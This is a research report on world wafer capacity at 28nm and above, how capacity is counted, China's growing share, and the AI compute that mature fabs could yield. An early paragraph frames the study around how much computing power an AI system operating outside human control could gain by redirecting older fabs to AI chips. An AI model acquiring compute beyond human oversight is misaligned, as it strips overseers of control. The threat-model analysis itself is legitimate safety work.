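# Global mature-node chip capacity, China's expansion of it, and the AI compute it could yield

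## What is a mature-node wafer, and how is fab capacity counted?

A mature-node chip is a semiconductor made with an older manufacturing process, defined here as one labelled 28 nanometres (nm) or above. These processes produce microcontrollers, power-management chips and many radio chips. Most of the world's chip factories, known as fabs, use them, and China is adding more of this capacity than any other country. US and allied export controls on advanced chipmaking do not cover most of this capacity.

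The fastest AI processors come from a handful of fabs, so an AI system operating outside human control might struggle to get more computing power than those fabs supply. Older fabs are far more numerous and could add to that supply by switching to AI chips. Estimates of how much they could add depend partly on units and categories that the industry uses loosely.

### Wafers, chips and node names

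A wafer is a thin disc, usually of silicon. A fab builds circuits on it by depositing a layer of material, printing a pattern and etching the layer to match, then repeating the cycle many times. Cutting up the finished wafer gives dozens to thousands of chips, or dies, which other factories package and test. Capacity figures cover only the wafer stage. *Chips, nodes and wafers*, a 2024 taxonomy from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and "others". Logic chips, which include AI processors, process digital data.

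A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as 28nm, once referred to a length. Journalist Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) traces the name to two dimensions. Gate length is roughly the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, and metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. In the 1970s and 1980s the two were about equal, and each generation cut both by 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

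Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the 130nm node had 70nm gates, and Intel's 22nm process of 2011 had 26nm gates, a 40nm half-pitch and other features 8nm wide. The numbers in node names nevertheless kept shrinking on schedule. Each was 70% of the one before, according to an industry roadmap from the engineering society IEEE, cited by the trade publication EDACafe (2020). Today "28nm" identifies a generation of technology, and two companies' processes with the same name can differ in density.

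### Flat transistors and FinFETs

The largest physical change near the 28nm line is in the transistor's shape. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate controls whether current flows through a channel. At 28nm the channel is planar, meaning it lies flat in the surface of the wafer, with the gate on top. As gates get shorter, a gate in that position controls the channel poorly, and current leaks through when the transistor should be off.

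A FinFET solves this by raising the channel into a thin upright fin, which the gate wraps on three sides. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest maker of chips designed by other firms. According to its *Transistor Structure*, it used planar transistors until 2014, when it put FinFETs into production at 16nm. Intel had already switched at 22nm. Other manufacturers call their equivalent of TSMC's 16nm process 14nm, so the two are commonly labelled "16/14nm".

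*A 16nm FinFET CMOS technology for mobile SoC and computing applications* (2013) reports that TSMC's 16nm process fit twice as much logic into the same area as its 28nm planar process. Designers could also have either more than 35% higher speed or more than 55% lower power use. Choosing speed would give, at best, about 2.7 times as much arithmetic from the same area of silicon. The 16nm process is more complex and expensive, which is why many products never moved to it.

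### Where immersion lithography becomes necessary

Lithography is the printing step. A machine called a scanner shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest half-pitch it can print is roughly

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the practical ceiling for "dry" scanners using 193nm light at about 0.9, good enough for the 65nm generation.

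Immersion lithography fills the gap between lens and wafer with a liquid, in practice water, which raises the maximum aperture. ASML (2006), the Dutch company that dominates the scanner market, announced an immersion model with an aperture of 1.35 and described that as close to the practical limit for water. With k at 0.25, the formula gives a half-pitch of 52nm for a dry aperture of 0.93 and 36nm for an immersion aperture of 1.35. A single immersion exposure can therefore print the 40nm half-pitch of Intel's 22nm process, but a single dry exposure cannot.

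According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a December 2025 study of the world's fabs, processes at the 40nm node and finer depend on immersion scanners. Mature-node fabs therefore include 28nm lines, which have these scanners, and 90nm and 180nm lines, which don't need them.

The threshold reflects industry practice more than a hard limit. Levenson, writing in a trade magazine, described a dry ASML scanner that could reach 40nm resolution by exposing each wafer twice, if the two patterns lined up to within 4nm. This technique, multi-patterning, also lets an immersion scanner print lines finer than 36nm. Each extra exposure takes up scanner time and adds another chance for misalignment to ruin chips.

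### Wafer starts and 8-inch equivalents

The standard measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process in a month. The OECD notes that this measure does not depend on the type of chip, the size of each die or the yield (the share of chips that work). It measures an area of silicon, so two fabs with the same capacity can produce very different numbers of usable chips. Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is a separate figure and is less widely available.

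Wafers come mainly in diameters of 150mm, 200mm and 300mm, which the industry calls 6-inch, 8-inch and 12-inch. To add up capacity across sizes, analysts convert wafers to 8-inch equivalents by area. A 12-inch wafer has (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, and a 6-inch wafer has 0.56 times the area. A fab that can start 100,000 12-inch wafers a month therefore has a monthly capacity of 225,000 8-inch equivalents.

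Confusing these units produces large errors. SEMI (2025), the trade association of chip-equipment and materials suppliers, forecast world capacity of 33.6 million 8-inch equivalents a month for 2025, covering all makers and chip types. *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, by the market research firm Yole Group, puts wafer demand in the same year at 8.7 million 12-inch equivalents a month, or 19.6 million 8-inch equivalents. Without that conversion, the two figures would appear to differ almost fourfold. Some of the remaining gap arises because SEMI's figure measures capacity and Yole's measures demand.

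Counts restricted to one wafer size can also mislead. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts the capacity of 8-inch fabs at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026. In a separate forecast, SEMI (2026) expects memory makers to have capacity for 4.1 million 12-inch wafers a month in the same year. The second number is about half the first but represents more silicon, equivalent to 9.2 million 8-inch wafers a month.

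SMIC is the leading contract chipmaker in mainland China. Its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives all wafer quantities in "standard logic 8-inch equivalent wafers" unless it specifies otherwise. Each standard logic 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 of these units, the usual area conversion. AnySilicon, a trade site, puts SMIC's capacity in the second quarter of 2026 at about 1.097 million units a month, or some 488,000 12-inch wafers. Capacity had risen by 19,000 units from the previous quarter. SMIC's management said it had added about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month, which converts to 18,000 units, so the two figures agree apart from rounding.

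### What counts as mature

Published figures for "mature" capacity differ even in the same units, because sources define "mature" differently. The most common cut-off is 28nm and above, but the OECD uses 20nm and above for mature logic. SEMI's January 2025 forecast had three bands: advanced (7nm and below), mainstream (8nm to 45nm) and mature (50nm and above). This puts 28nm in the same band as 14nm FinFET processes. SEMI's figure for mature capacity in 2025, 14 million 8-inch equivalents a month, therefore excludes all 28nm and 40nm lines. Adding the mainstream band's 15 million or so would include a lot of capacity below 28nm.

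Some counts cover only foundries. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, whereas an integrated manufacturer makes chips it has designed itself. Intel and Samsung do both. In SEMI's 2025 forecast, foundries account for 12.6 million of the 33.6 million 8-inch equivalents, a little over a third, so a country's share of foundry capacity can differ greatly from its share of all capacity. The distinction also matters for redirecting capacity, because a foundry already has routines for accepting outside designs.

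The mature share of capacity also depends on whether memory is counted. The same forecast included 4.5 million 8-inch equivalents a month for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and 3.7 million for 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage. Together they make up about a quarter of the world total. Most memory production uses processes finer than 22nm, according to the OECD. Excluding memory therefore shrinks the total but removes little mature capacity, which raises the mature share.

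Power devices are harder to classify by node because they switch large currents and voltages and benefit little from a finer process. Some fabs make them from silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of silicon. The OECD lists 475 fabs that can produce power devices, of which 256 make nothing else. A count of all wafers at 28nm and above includes these devices, but a line that makes only power devices lacks a process for dense digital logic, so the broadest totals are a poor guide to how many AI chips the fabs could produce.

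Adding together the OECD's totals by chip type would count many wafers two or three times, because the OECD counts a fab's entire capacity under every type the fab can make. A fab with 40,000 wafer starts a month that offers both analog and specialty memory processes appears as 40,000 in each category. Only about a quarter of the 244 fabs able to make mature logic make nothing else.

### Limits of the databases

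Nearly all public figures on fab capacity come from a few commercial databases. The third-quarter edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, 150 of which are not yet in volume production. SEMI's analysts build their figures from company filings, spending plans and construction schedules, and fill the gaps with what they call "best-educated estimates". As of September 2025, the OECD database covered 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production and 107 were planned or under construction. It draws heavily on SEMI's data, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

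The OECD describes the capacity figures as "educated guesses" and gives no confidence intervals because the data reflect the industry's assumptions rather than direct observation. SEMI records a single node for each fab, often the finest that the fab can run. In the OECD's example, SEMI might list a fab at 40nm while TechInsights, a rival data provider, splits the fab's capacity among 40, 65, 90 and 130nm. Recording one node per fab overstates capacity at the finer nodes. Within the mature range, it inflates the figures for 28nm and 40nm and understates those for older processes. It can also exclude a fab's 28nm wafers from the mature range if the fab has a 14nm line.

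Data on Chinese capacity are the least reliable. China's chipmakers have little reason to publish their capacity or utilisation while other governments complain of excess supply, and commercial databases have at times added Chinese fabs only after the press reported on them. The OECD concludes that China's true capacity is probably higher than the OECD's own estimate, but doesn't say by how much. Forecasts, however, overstate capacity because companies delay or cancel projects. The OECD cites Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, as one example.

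### Units of AI compute

The other half of the calculation is the speed of each AI chip, which manufacturers rate in trillions of operations per second. An operation is one multiplication or addition, the steps that make up most of a neural network's work. The rating is a peak that real programs don't reach, because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An 8-bit integer can represent 256 whole numbers. Formats with 16 or 32 bits usually hold floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation and cover a wider range with more precision. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits, and halving the bits usually doubles peak speed. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip, is commonly rated at 320 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 640 trillion at 8 bits. Comparing one chip's 8-bit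 speed with another's 32-bit speed can therefore mislead by a factor of about four.

An H100-equivalent expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The *AI Chip Sales* database, from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, about 2,000 trillion operations a second, and multiplies by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts about 600,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips into 460,000 H100-equivalents this way. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. A hypothetical 28nm chip rated at 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second would count as a hundredth of an H100, so a hundred of them would count as one H100. The unit does not account for the time and electricity needed to make those hundred chips work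 together.

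## How much of the world's wafer capacity is at 28nm and above, and where is it?

Roughly 60% of the world's wafer capacity is at 28nm and above, or about 22 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in 2026. China probably has at least a third of that. These figures are estimates, because the public data don't separate capacity at 28nm and above from capacity below 28nm.

### Capacity by economy and chip type

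China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the world's working capacity in September 2025, according to the OECD, which assigns each fab to the economy where it stands, whoever owns it. Samsung's memory fabs in China therefore count as Chinese capacity. The OECD's chart shows China at about 12 to 13 million 8-inch wafer equivalents a month. Japan had more than 5 million. The European Union, taken as one economy, had about 2 million and would rank sixth.

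The table lists the three largest holders of each type of capacity in September 2025, in millions of 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Commodity memory means DRAM and NAND, and specialty memory covers smaller markets such as NOR flash.

| Chip type | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and discrete | China 6.28 | Taiwan 2.42 | Japan 1.60 |
| Mature logic (20nm and above) | China 4.23 | Taiwan 2.48 | Japan 1.24 |
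| Analog | China 3.64 | Taiwan 2.09 | US 1.90 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18 | China 0.92 | US 0.67 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea 4.58 | China 2.37 | Japan 2.21 |
| Advanced logic (below 20nm) | Taiwan 1.55 | US 0.84 | China 0.39 |

China leads in capacity for power, analog and mature logic chips, the types that rely most on older processes. Its widest lead over Taiwan is in power chips, where it has 2.6 times Taiwan's capacity, compared with 1.7 times in mature logic. In advanced logic, China has a quarter of Taiwan's capacity.

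China's six entries add up to 17.8 million, about 5 million more than its total capacity, because one fab can appear in several rows. The overlap is larger than that difference, since China's total also includes fabs that appear in none of the rows. The OECD could not assign a chip type to 375 fabs worldwide, nearly a third of those in regular production, so some of the figures in the table must be too low.

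The OECD's data allow a rough world total within a single row, where double counting is not a problem. The OECD lists 244 fabs that can make mature logic, with an average capacity of 47,000 wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents). Multiplying the two gives 11.5 million wafers a month, of which China has 37%, Taiwan 22% and Japan 11%. The same calculation for advanced logic (48 fabs averaging 72,000) gives 3.5 million, of which Taiwan has 45%, the United States 24% and China 11%.

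The world therefore has about three times as much capacity that can make mature logic as capacity that can make advanced logic. It is unknown how much of this capacity actually makes logic. A fab that offers processes for logic, analog and power chips may run most of its wafers through just one of these processes, and the OECD notes that neither of its commercial data suppliers records the split.

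### The spread across nodes

The OECD also divides capacity into seven node bands, from below 6nm to 300nm. South Korea is the most concentrated of the large producers, with almost 80% of its capacity between 6nm and 22nm, where Samsung and SK Hynix make memory. Taiwan has the most capacity below 6nm because of TSMC. Japan and the United States have fabs across most of the range. Judging by the OECD's chart, China's capacity is heaviest from 22nm to just below 45nm and from 90nm to 300nm.

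The band from 22nm to below 45nm contains the densest mature processes, which are 28nm, 32nm and 40nm. It also includes 22nm, which falls just outside the definition of mature used here. Microcontrollers are a typical product of this band. Makers use the next band, 45nm to below 90nm, for radio chips and for mixed-signal chips, which combine analog and digital circuits. Power-management chips come mostly from the band from 90nm to below 180nm, and many discrete power devices and analog chips come from processes at 180nm and above.

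Capacity figures for a single node are much less reliable than figures for a range of nodes. Samsung's website lists 70, 90, 130 and 180nm processes for foundry customers, but SEMI's database includes none of them. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, advertises 28, 55 and 130nm processes that are missing from its SEMI entry, which does include 9nm and 180nm processes that the company doesn't advertise. The OECD gives these examples to explain why it publishes no capacity figure for 28nm logic alone.

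### Estimating the mature share

SEMI's totals are a better basis for a world share because they count each wafer once. SEMI forecast capacity of 33.6 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month for 2025, almost the same as the 33.7 million in SEMI (2024) half a year earlier. In its third-quarter 2026 edition, SEMI expects capacity to grow by 5% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 35.3 million.

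SEMI expects 8-inch fabs to have capacity for 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026, or 22% of the world total. Their processes fall between 80nm and 350nm in SEMI's data, so all of that capacity is mature, and the mature share of world capacity is at least 22%.

At most 93% of the world's wafer capacity is at 28nm and above, a ceiling that excludes only capacity at 7nm and below. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that capacity at 7nm and below would be 1.16 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2026, or 2.6 million 8-inch equivalents.

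Narrowing this range requires subtracting memory capacity, as well as capacity for logic made between 7nm and 20nm. SEMI forecasts that memory makers will have capacity for 4.1 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2026. The OECD's data imply that logic capacity below 20nm was 3.5 million 8-inch equivalents in 2025. SEMI's figure for 7nm and below that year was 982,000 12-inch wafers, or 2.2 million 8-inch equivalents, which leaves about 1.3 million between 7nm and 20nm.

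| Step | Calculation | Millions of 8-inch equivalents a month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity | 33.6 × 1.05 | 35.3 |
| Less 7nm and below | 1.16 × 2.25 | −2.6 |
| Less other logic below 20nm | 3.5 − 2.2 | −1.3 |
| Less memory | 4.1 × 2.25 | −9.2 |
| Mature capacity | | 22.2 (63% of the total) |

This calculation treats all memory as finer than 28nm and everything else at 20nm or above as mature. It therefore leaves out some memory made on older processes and includes some logic made on 20nm and 22nm lines, so the two errors partly offset each other.

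The size of the memory sector affects the mature share more. In the OECD's data for 2025, South Korea, China and Japan alone have commodity memory capacity of 9.2 million 8-inch wafer equivalents, as much as SEMI expects for the whole world in 2026. Adding about 1.3 million for Taiwan, read from the OECD's chart, would lower the mature share to 59%.

SEMI's node bands for 2025 give a similar range, from 58% to 65%. The 8nm to 45nm band has 15 million 8-inch equivalent wafers. Subtracting 8.2 million for DRAM and NAND and 1.3 million for advanced logic leaves 5.5 million. Adding the 14 million at 50nm and above brings mature capacity to 19.5 million, or 58% of the 33.6 million total. However, SEMI's three bands add up to only 31.2 million. If the missing 2.4 million is all mature, the share rises to 65%.

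The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, gives a figure within this range. Using SEMI's December 2024 database, SIA (2025) reports that chips at 28nm and above account for "roughly 60%" of fab capacity. The two estimates are only partly independent, because both draw on SEMI.

The same document puts 2023 mature capacity at 8.5 million wafers a month without stating the wafer size, but SIA almost certainly means 12-inch equivalents. World capacity that year was 29.6 million 8-inch equivalents a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Production Capacity Expected to Surpass 30 Million Wafers per Month*. If SIA's wafers were 8-inch, mature chips would make up only 29% of world capacity, half the share SIA reports. If they were 12-inch, the figure would convert to 19.1 million 8-inch equivalents, or 65%. Reading SIA's number as 8-inch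 wafers would therefore understate mature capacity by more than half.

### How much of it is on 12-inch wafers

The 22 million covers very different kinds of fab. In June 2025, SEMI forecast that 12-inch capacity would grow 7% a year to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, which implies about 9.7 million in 2026. In March 2023, SEMI had forecast that China would have 2.4 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2026, or 25% of world capacity, which implies a similar total of 9.6 million.

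Capacity of 9.7 million 12-inch wafers a month equals 21.8 million in 8-inch equivalents. According to the OECD, all advanced logic and memory fabs now use 12-inch wafers, so the 13.1 million removed above can be subtracted entirely from this figure. That leaves 8.7 million, or about 3.9 million 12-inch wafers a month. The 8-inch fabs contribute 7.9 million, and fabs that use 6-inch or smaller wafers account for the remaining 5.6 million or so. This last figure is the least certain because it is calculated by subtraction and so includes the errors in all the others.

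Only about 40% of mature capacity is in 12-inch fabs, which run the 28nm and 40nm processes, so the capacity most relevant to AI chips is far below total mature capacity. Based on SEMI's node ranges for 2025, non-memory capacity between 20nm and 45nm was about 5.5 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or 2.4 million 12-inch wafers. This is probably too high, because SEMI tends to count a fab's entire capacity at its finest node.

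### Foundries, memory and the 7-to-3 ratio

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks foundries closely, has a widely quoted forecast with a higher mature share. In *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), it expects the ratio of mature to advanced capacity to stay at about 7 to 3 from 2023 to 2027. TrendForce doesn't define the set of manufacturers, but it gives Taiwan 49% of mature capacity in 2023. That figure is plausible only for foundries, since Taiwan has about 22% of mature logic capacity across all makers in the OECD's data.

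Most of the difference between 70% and 63% comes from memory. Foundries make almost no DRAM or NAND, so a count of foundries leaves out 9 million 8-inch equivalents of mostly advanced capacity. Excluding memory from the world total would raise the mature share from 63% to 85%.

Counting only foundries brings the mature-node share back down. It removes a lot of mature capacity, because the companies that make their own power and analog chips rely almost entirely on older processes. The count still includes TSMC and Samsung, which have much of the world's advanced logic capacity.

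TrendForce's ratio fits the other data reasonably well. SEMI forecast foundry capacity of 12.6 million 8-inch equivalents in 2025, which the ratio splits into 8.8 million mature and 3.8 million advanced. The OECD's figures imply 3.5 million of advanced logic capacity for all makers, including Intel, so the true foundry ratio of mature to advanced capacity may be closer to 3 to 1.

Either way, foundries have about 9 million of the 22 million equivalents, and integrated manufacturers have most of the rest. China and Taiwan are the only economies where foundries supply more than half of capacity, according to OECD data on the 50 largest manufacturers. Mature fabs that routinely accept other companies' designs are therefore more concentrated in China and Taiwan than mature fabs in general.

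### China's share

Published estimates of China's share range from 19% to 42%, mainly because they count different things. In SIA's series, which covers all chipmakers at 28nm and above, China's share rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. TrendForce's 2023 estimate for foundries was 29%, and it expected 33% by 2027. TrendForce's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* (2024) forecast that Chinese companies would have more than 25% of the ten largest foundries' mature capacity by the end of 2025.

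The estimates for finer mature nodes are more recent. Liang and Li, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, forecast China's share of foundry capacity at 28nm only. In March 2026, SEMI's China president, Lily Feng, put China's share of the wider 22nm to 40nm range higher, at 37% in 2026 and 42% by 2028, according to Inside Retail Asia's *How will China's chip growth reshape global retail supply chains* (2026).

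Other figures for China's share also count advanced chips and memory. China had 19.1% of the world's integrated circuit capacity at the end of 2023, according to the trade outlet Evertiq. SEMI expected China's capacity to grow 13% to 8.6 million wafers a month in 2024, which implies 7.6 million in 2023, or about 26% of the world total of 29.6 million. Yole Group expects mainland Chinese foundries to have about 30% of all foundry capacity by 2031.

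| China's share | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 2015 | All makers, 28nm and above | SIA |
| 33% | 2023 | All makers, 28nm and above | SIA |
| 29% | 2023 | Foundries, mature nodes | TrendForce |
| 33% | 2027, forecast from 2023 | Foundries, mature nodes | TrendForce |
| Over 25% | End of 2025, forecast from 2024 | Chinese companies among the ten largest foundries, mature nodes | TrendForce |
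| About 37% | September 2025 | All makers, fabs able to make logic at 20nm and above | Calculated from OECD data |
| 37% | 2026, forecast | 22nm to 40nm | Inside Retail Asia |
| 42% | 2028, forecast | 22nm to 40nm | Inside Retail Asia |
| 31% | 2027, forecast | Foundries, 28nm only | Liang and Li |
| 19.1% | End of 2023 | Integrated circuits, all nodes | Evertiq |
| About 26% | 2023 | All makers, all nodes | Calculated from SEMI data |
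| 25% | 2026, forecast from 2023 | 12-inch fabs, all nodes | SEMI |
| About 30% | 2031, forecast | Foundries, all nodes | Yole Group |

Differences in what each source counts probably explain several of the gaps. Evertiq's figure covers only integrated circuits. It leaves out discrete power devices, and power is China's largest category in the OECD's data, which would help explain why Evertiq's share for 2023 is about seven points below SEMI's. TrendForce's "over 25%" omits every Chinese foundry outside the world's top ten. It also counts by company instead of location, so it leaves out the fabs that TSMC and UMC run in China. At 28nm, a count of foundry capacity gives full weight to TSMC and UMC, which are both strong at that node.

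SIA's 33% is the only figure that covers all makers and matches this report's definition of mature, but it is three years old. SIA also lobbies for American chipmakers and presents the number as evidence that China is overbuilding. The later estimates of China's share are 37% for both mature logic and 22nm to 40nm, which suggests that its share of all mature capacity is now somewhat above a third.

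A 37% share of the 2.4 million 12-inch wafers a month estimated above would give China about 900,000 between 20nm and 45nm. This is better treated as an upper estimate, because SMIC's capacity across all nodes is only about 490,000.

### Capacity outside China

Most mature capacity is still outside China, but that portion has grown slowly. Subtracting China from SIA's totals leaves 4.8 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month in 2015 and 5.5 million in 2023, a rise of 15%. In 8-inch fabs, where much of the oldest equipment runs, China had only 22% of capacity in 2023, according to SEMI. Japan had 16%, Taiwan 15%, the Americas 14%, and Europe and the Middle East combined 14%.

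Taiwan's mature capacity belongs largely to foundries. TSMC and UMC run 12-inch lines at 28nm and 40nm, PSMC also has 12-inch fabs, and Vanguard has specialised in 8-inch wafers. According to TrendForce's 2023 release, UMC leads the world in the 40nm and 28nm high-voltage processes used for display-driver chips, followed by GlobalFoundries.

Integrated manufacturers are more prominent elsewhere. Texas Instruments makes analog chips in the United States, Infineon and Bosch make power chips in Germany, and STMicroelectronics has fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Sony, Toshiba and Renesas are among the five companies with the most capacity in Japan, though another 68 companies operate fabs there.

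TSMC and Samsung, the largest foundries, have been cutting capacity on their older, 8-inch lines since the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). TrendForce expects world 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking until mid-2027, but SEMI forecasts growth of 3% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecasts may differ because TrendForce's comes from its research on foundries, whereas SEMI covers all makers and expects 16 new high-volume 8-inch fabs to start operating in 2026.

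TSMC also plans to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity over the next one to three years. It is moving slowly because customers for its most advanced chips also need mature ones, such as the controllers that manage servers. Other customers need time to qualify a new supplier. Some orders have already moved to UMC, and more may go to VSMC, a fab that Vanguard and the Dutch chipmaker NXP are building in Singapore with some technology licensed from TSMC. Such cuts raise China's share even if no Chinese fab expands.

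Other lines are staying open but changing products. Taiwanese foundries are moving capacity at 90nm and above from display drivers and image sensors to power-management chips, which AI servers need in growing numbers. TrendForce reports that some of the displaced customers have turned to Chinese foundries.

Mature fabs can also make parts for the packages that hold AI processors. Liang (2026) describes a growing market for silicon interposers, which carry the wiring between a processor and its memory, in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*. An interposer needs no dense logic, so an older line can make one. Interposer wafers count as mature capacity and already contribute to the supply of AI compute, although they perform no calculations.

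New mature fabs outside China are mostly for analog and power chips. The OECD lists upcoming analog capacity of 0.64 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the United States, where Texas Instruments is among the biggest builders. Germany has 0.32 million upcoming for power chips and 0.27 million for analog, though these two figures may overlap.

The OECD's data show no upcoming mature-logic capacity in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Japan has 0.18 million upcoming and Germany 0.09 million, together a third of China's 0.81 million.

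## How fast is China adding mature-node capacity?

China's two largest foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, raised their combined capacity by 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from 1.57 million to 1.75 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Some of SMIC's growth is at processes finer than 28nm. Smaller foundries and makers of power chips are expanding too, but the total for all Chinese mature fabs is less certain.

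### National totals

In September 2025, the OECD listed upcoming mature-logic capacity in China of 0.81 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, which would add 19% to what China already had. If all of it is in 12-inch fabs, that is 360,000 12-inch wafers a month.

China also had upcoming capacity of 0.57 million for analog chips and 0.48 million for power chips, equal to 16% and 8% of its existing capacity for each. Some capacity may be counted under more than one type, so the total addition is between 0.81 million and 1.86 million. The OECD's figures don't give a yearly rate, because the projects they cover may finish years apart and some may never finish.

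The world's largest upcoming projects are for memory and are outside China. South Korea has 2.36 million 8-inch equivalents of upcoming commodity memory capacity and the United States has 1.71 million, compared with 0.38 million in China.

TrendForce (2026) attributes nearly 70% of the expansion in 12-inch mature foundry capacity to Chinese companies and calls expansion elsewhere "relatively moderate". China's share of net growth across 8-inch and 12-inch wafers is probably higher than 70%, because TSMC and Samsung are shrinking their 8-inch lines.

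Equipment spending is a less direct measure. According to SEMI (2026), chipmakers in China bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, 0.5% less than in 2024. China's share of world purchases fell from 42% to 36%, mainly because spending in Taiwan rose by 90%. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that China would remain the largest market through 2028, with slower growth in 2026.

These purchases can't all be for mature fabs. SMIC and Hua Hong budgeted about $33 billion for five large 12-inch projects that they announced between 2020 and 2023, with a combined planned capacity of 423,000 wafers a month. That is roughly $78,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, including buildings. At that rate, the 360,000 wafers a month of upcoming capacity on the OECD's list would cost about $28 billion, well under one year of China's equipment spending. Much of the money must therefore go to memory, logic chips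 at finer nodes, other kinds of chips, upgrades to existing lines or fabs missing from the OECD's list. SEMI says the 2025 spending goes to mature nodes and "select advanced capacity", but doesn't give the split.

### Projects by company

The table lists the main foundries and two makers of power and analog chips. Capacities are monthly, and planned figures are the companies' own targets for each site once it is finished.

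| Company and site | Process | Wafer size | Latest capacity | Planned capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, all sites | All nodes | 8-inch and 12-inch | 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents (Q3 2026) | No company-wide target | Expanding |
| SMIC, newer fabs in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin | 28nm and above | 12-inch | Part of SMIC's total | 340,000 12-inch wafers (announced 2020–2022) | At least 75,000 still to install |
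| Hua Hong, all sites | Mostly 40nm and above | 8-inch and 12-inch | 636,000 8-inch equivalents (Q3 2026) | No company-wide target | Expanding |
| Hua Hong, Wuxi second phase | 65nm to 40nm | 12-inch | Part of Hua Hong's total | 83,000 12-inch wafers (announced 2023) | Fab 9A in production |
| Hua Hong, Wuxi third phase | Specialty processes | 12-inch | None yet | No public figure | Under construction |
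| Huali Micro, Shanghai | 65nm to 40nm | 12-inch | About 43,000 12-inch wafers shipped a month (Q3 2026) | No public figure | Part of Hua Hong since September 2026 |
| Nexchip, Hefei | 150nm to 40nm | 12-inch | Over 100,000 12-inch wafers (2024) | No public total | Supply tight in May 2026 |
| CanSemi, Guangzhou | 180nm to 55nm | 12-inch | No recent public figure | 80,000 12-inch wafers in three phases | Seeking a share listing in June 2026 |
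| China Resources Microelectronics, Shenzhen | 40nm and above, power and analog | 12-inch | No recent public figure | 40,000 12-inch wafers | In production since the end of 2024 |
| Silan, Xiamen | Analog | 12-inch | None at announcement | 45,000 12-inch wafers | Announced October 2025 |

SMIC's monthly capacity passed 1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers during 2025, according to its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). It was 1.023 million in the third quarter of that year. It reached 1.117 million a year later, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何* (2026) from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The increase over the year equals about 42,000 12-inch wafers a month.

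SMIC doesn't break down its capacity by node, so it's uncertain how much of the new capacity is mature. Its total includes the Shanghai subsidiary SMSC, which runs its FinFET processes. The four newer sites are for 28nm and above. Their targets are 100,000 12-inch wafers a month each in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and 40,000 in Shenzhen. SMIC is also still adding 28nm products. SMIC says a low-leakage process for connected devices and phones has entered mass production "at a certain scale". A version with built-in flash memory for car controllers is still in development.

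SMIC had capacity for about 521,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of 2020 and has since added 596,000. The four sites have a combined target of 340,000 12-inch wafers a month, or 765,000 8-inch equivalents. Even if all the added capacity were at these sites, they would still be 169,000 equivalents, or 75,000 12-inch wafers, short of that target. The actual shortfall must be larger, because SMIC has also expanded elsewhere.

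Hua Hong is growing faster than SMIC in percentage terms. Its capacity was 636,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, up 17% from 543,000 a year earlier, according to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor's quarterly results, *二零二六年第三季度業績公佈* (2026). The increase of 93,000 is almost the same as SMIC's, but Hua Hong started from a base about half the size. About 95% of Hua Hong's capital spending in the quarter went to 12-inch fabs, so most of the new capacity is probably there.

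In September 2026 Hua Hong completed its purchase of Huali Micro, a sister company that already ran a 12-inch fab in Shanghai. The purchase transferred existing capacity and added nothing to China's total. Hua Hong has restated its 2025 capacity to include Huali Micro, so the 17% is real growth. Comparing the new figure with the 2025 figure Hua Hong originally published would overstate that growth.

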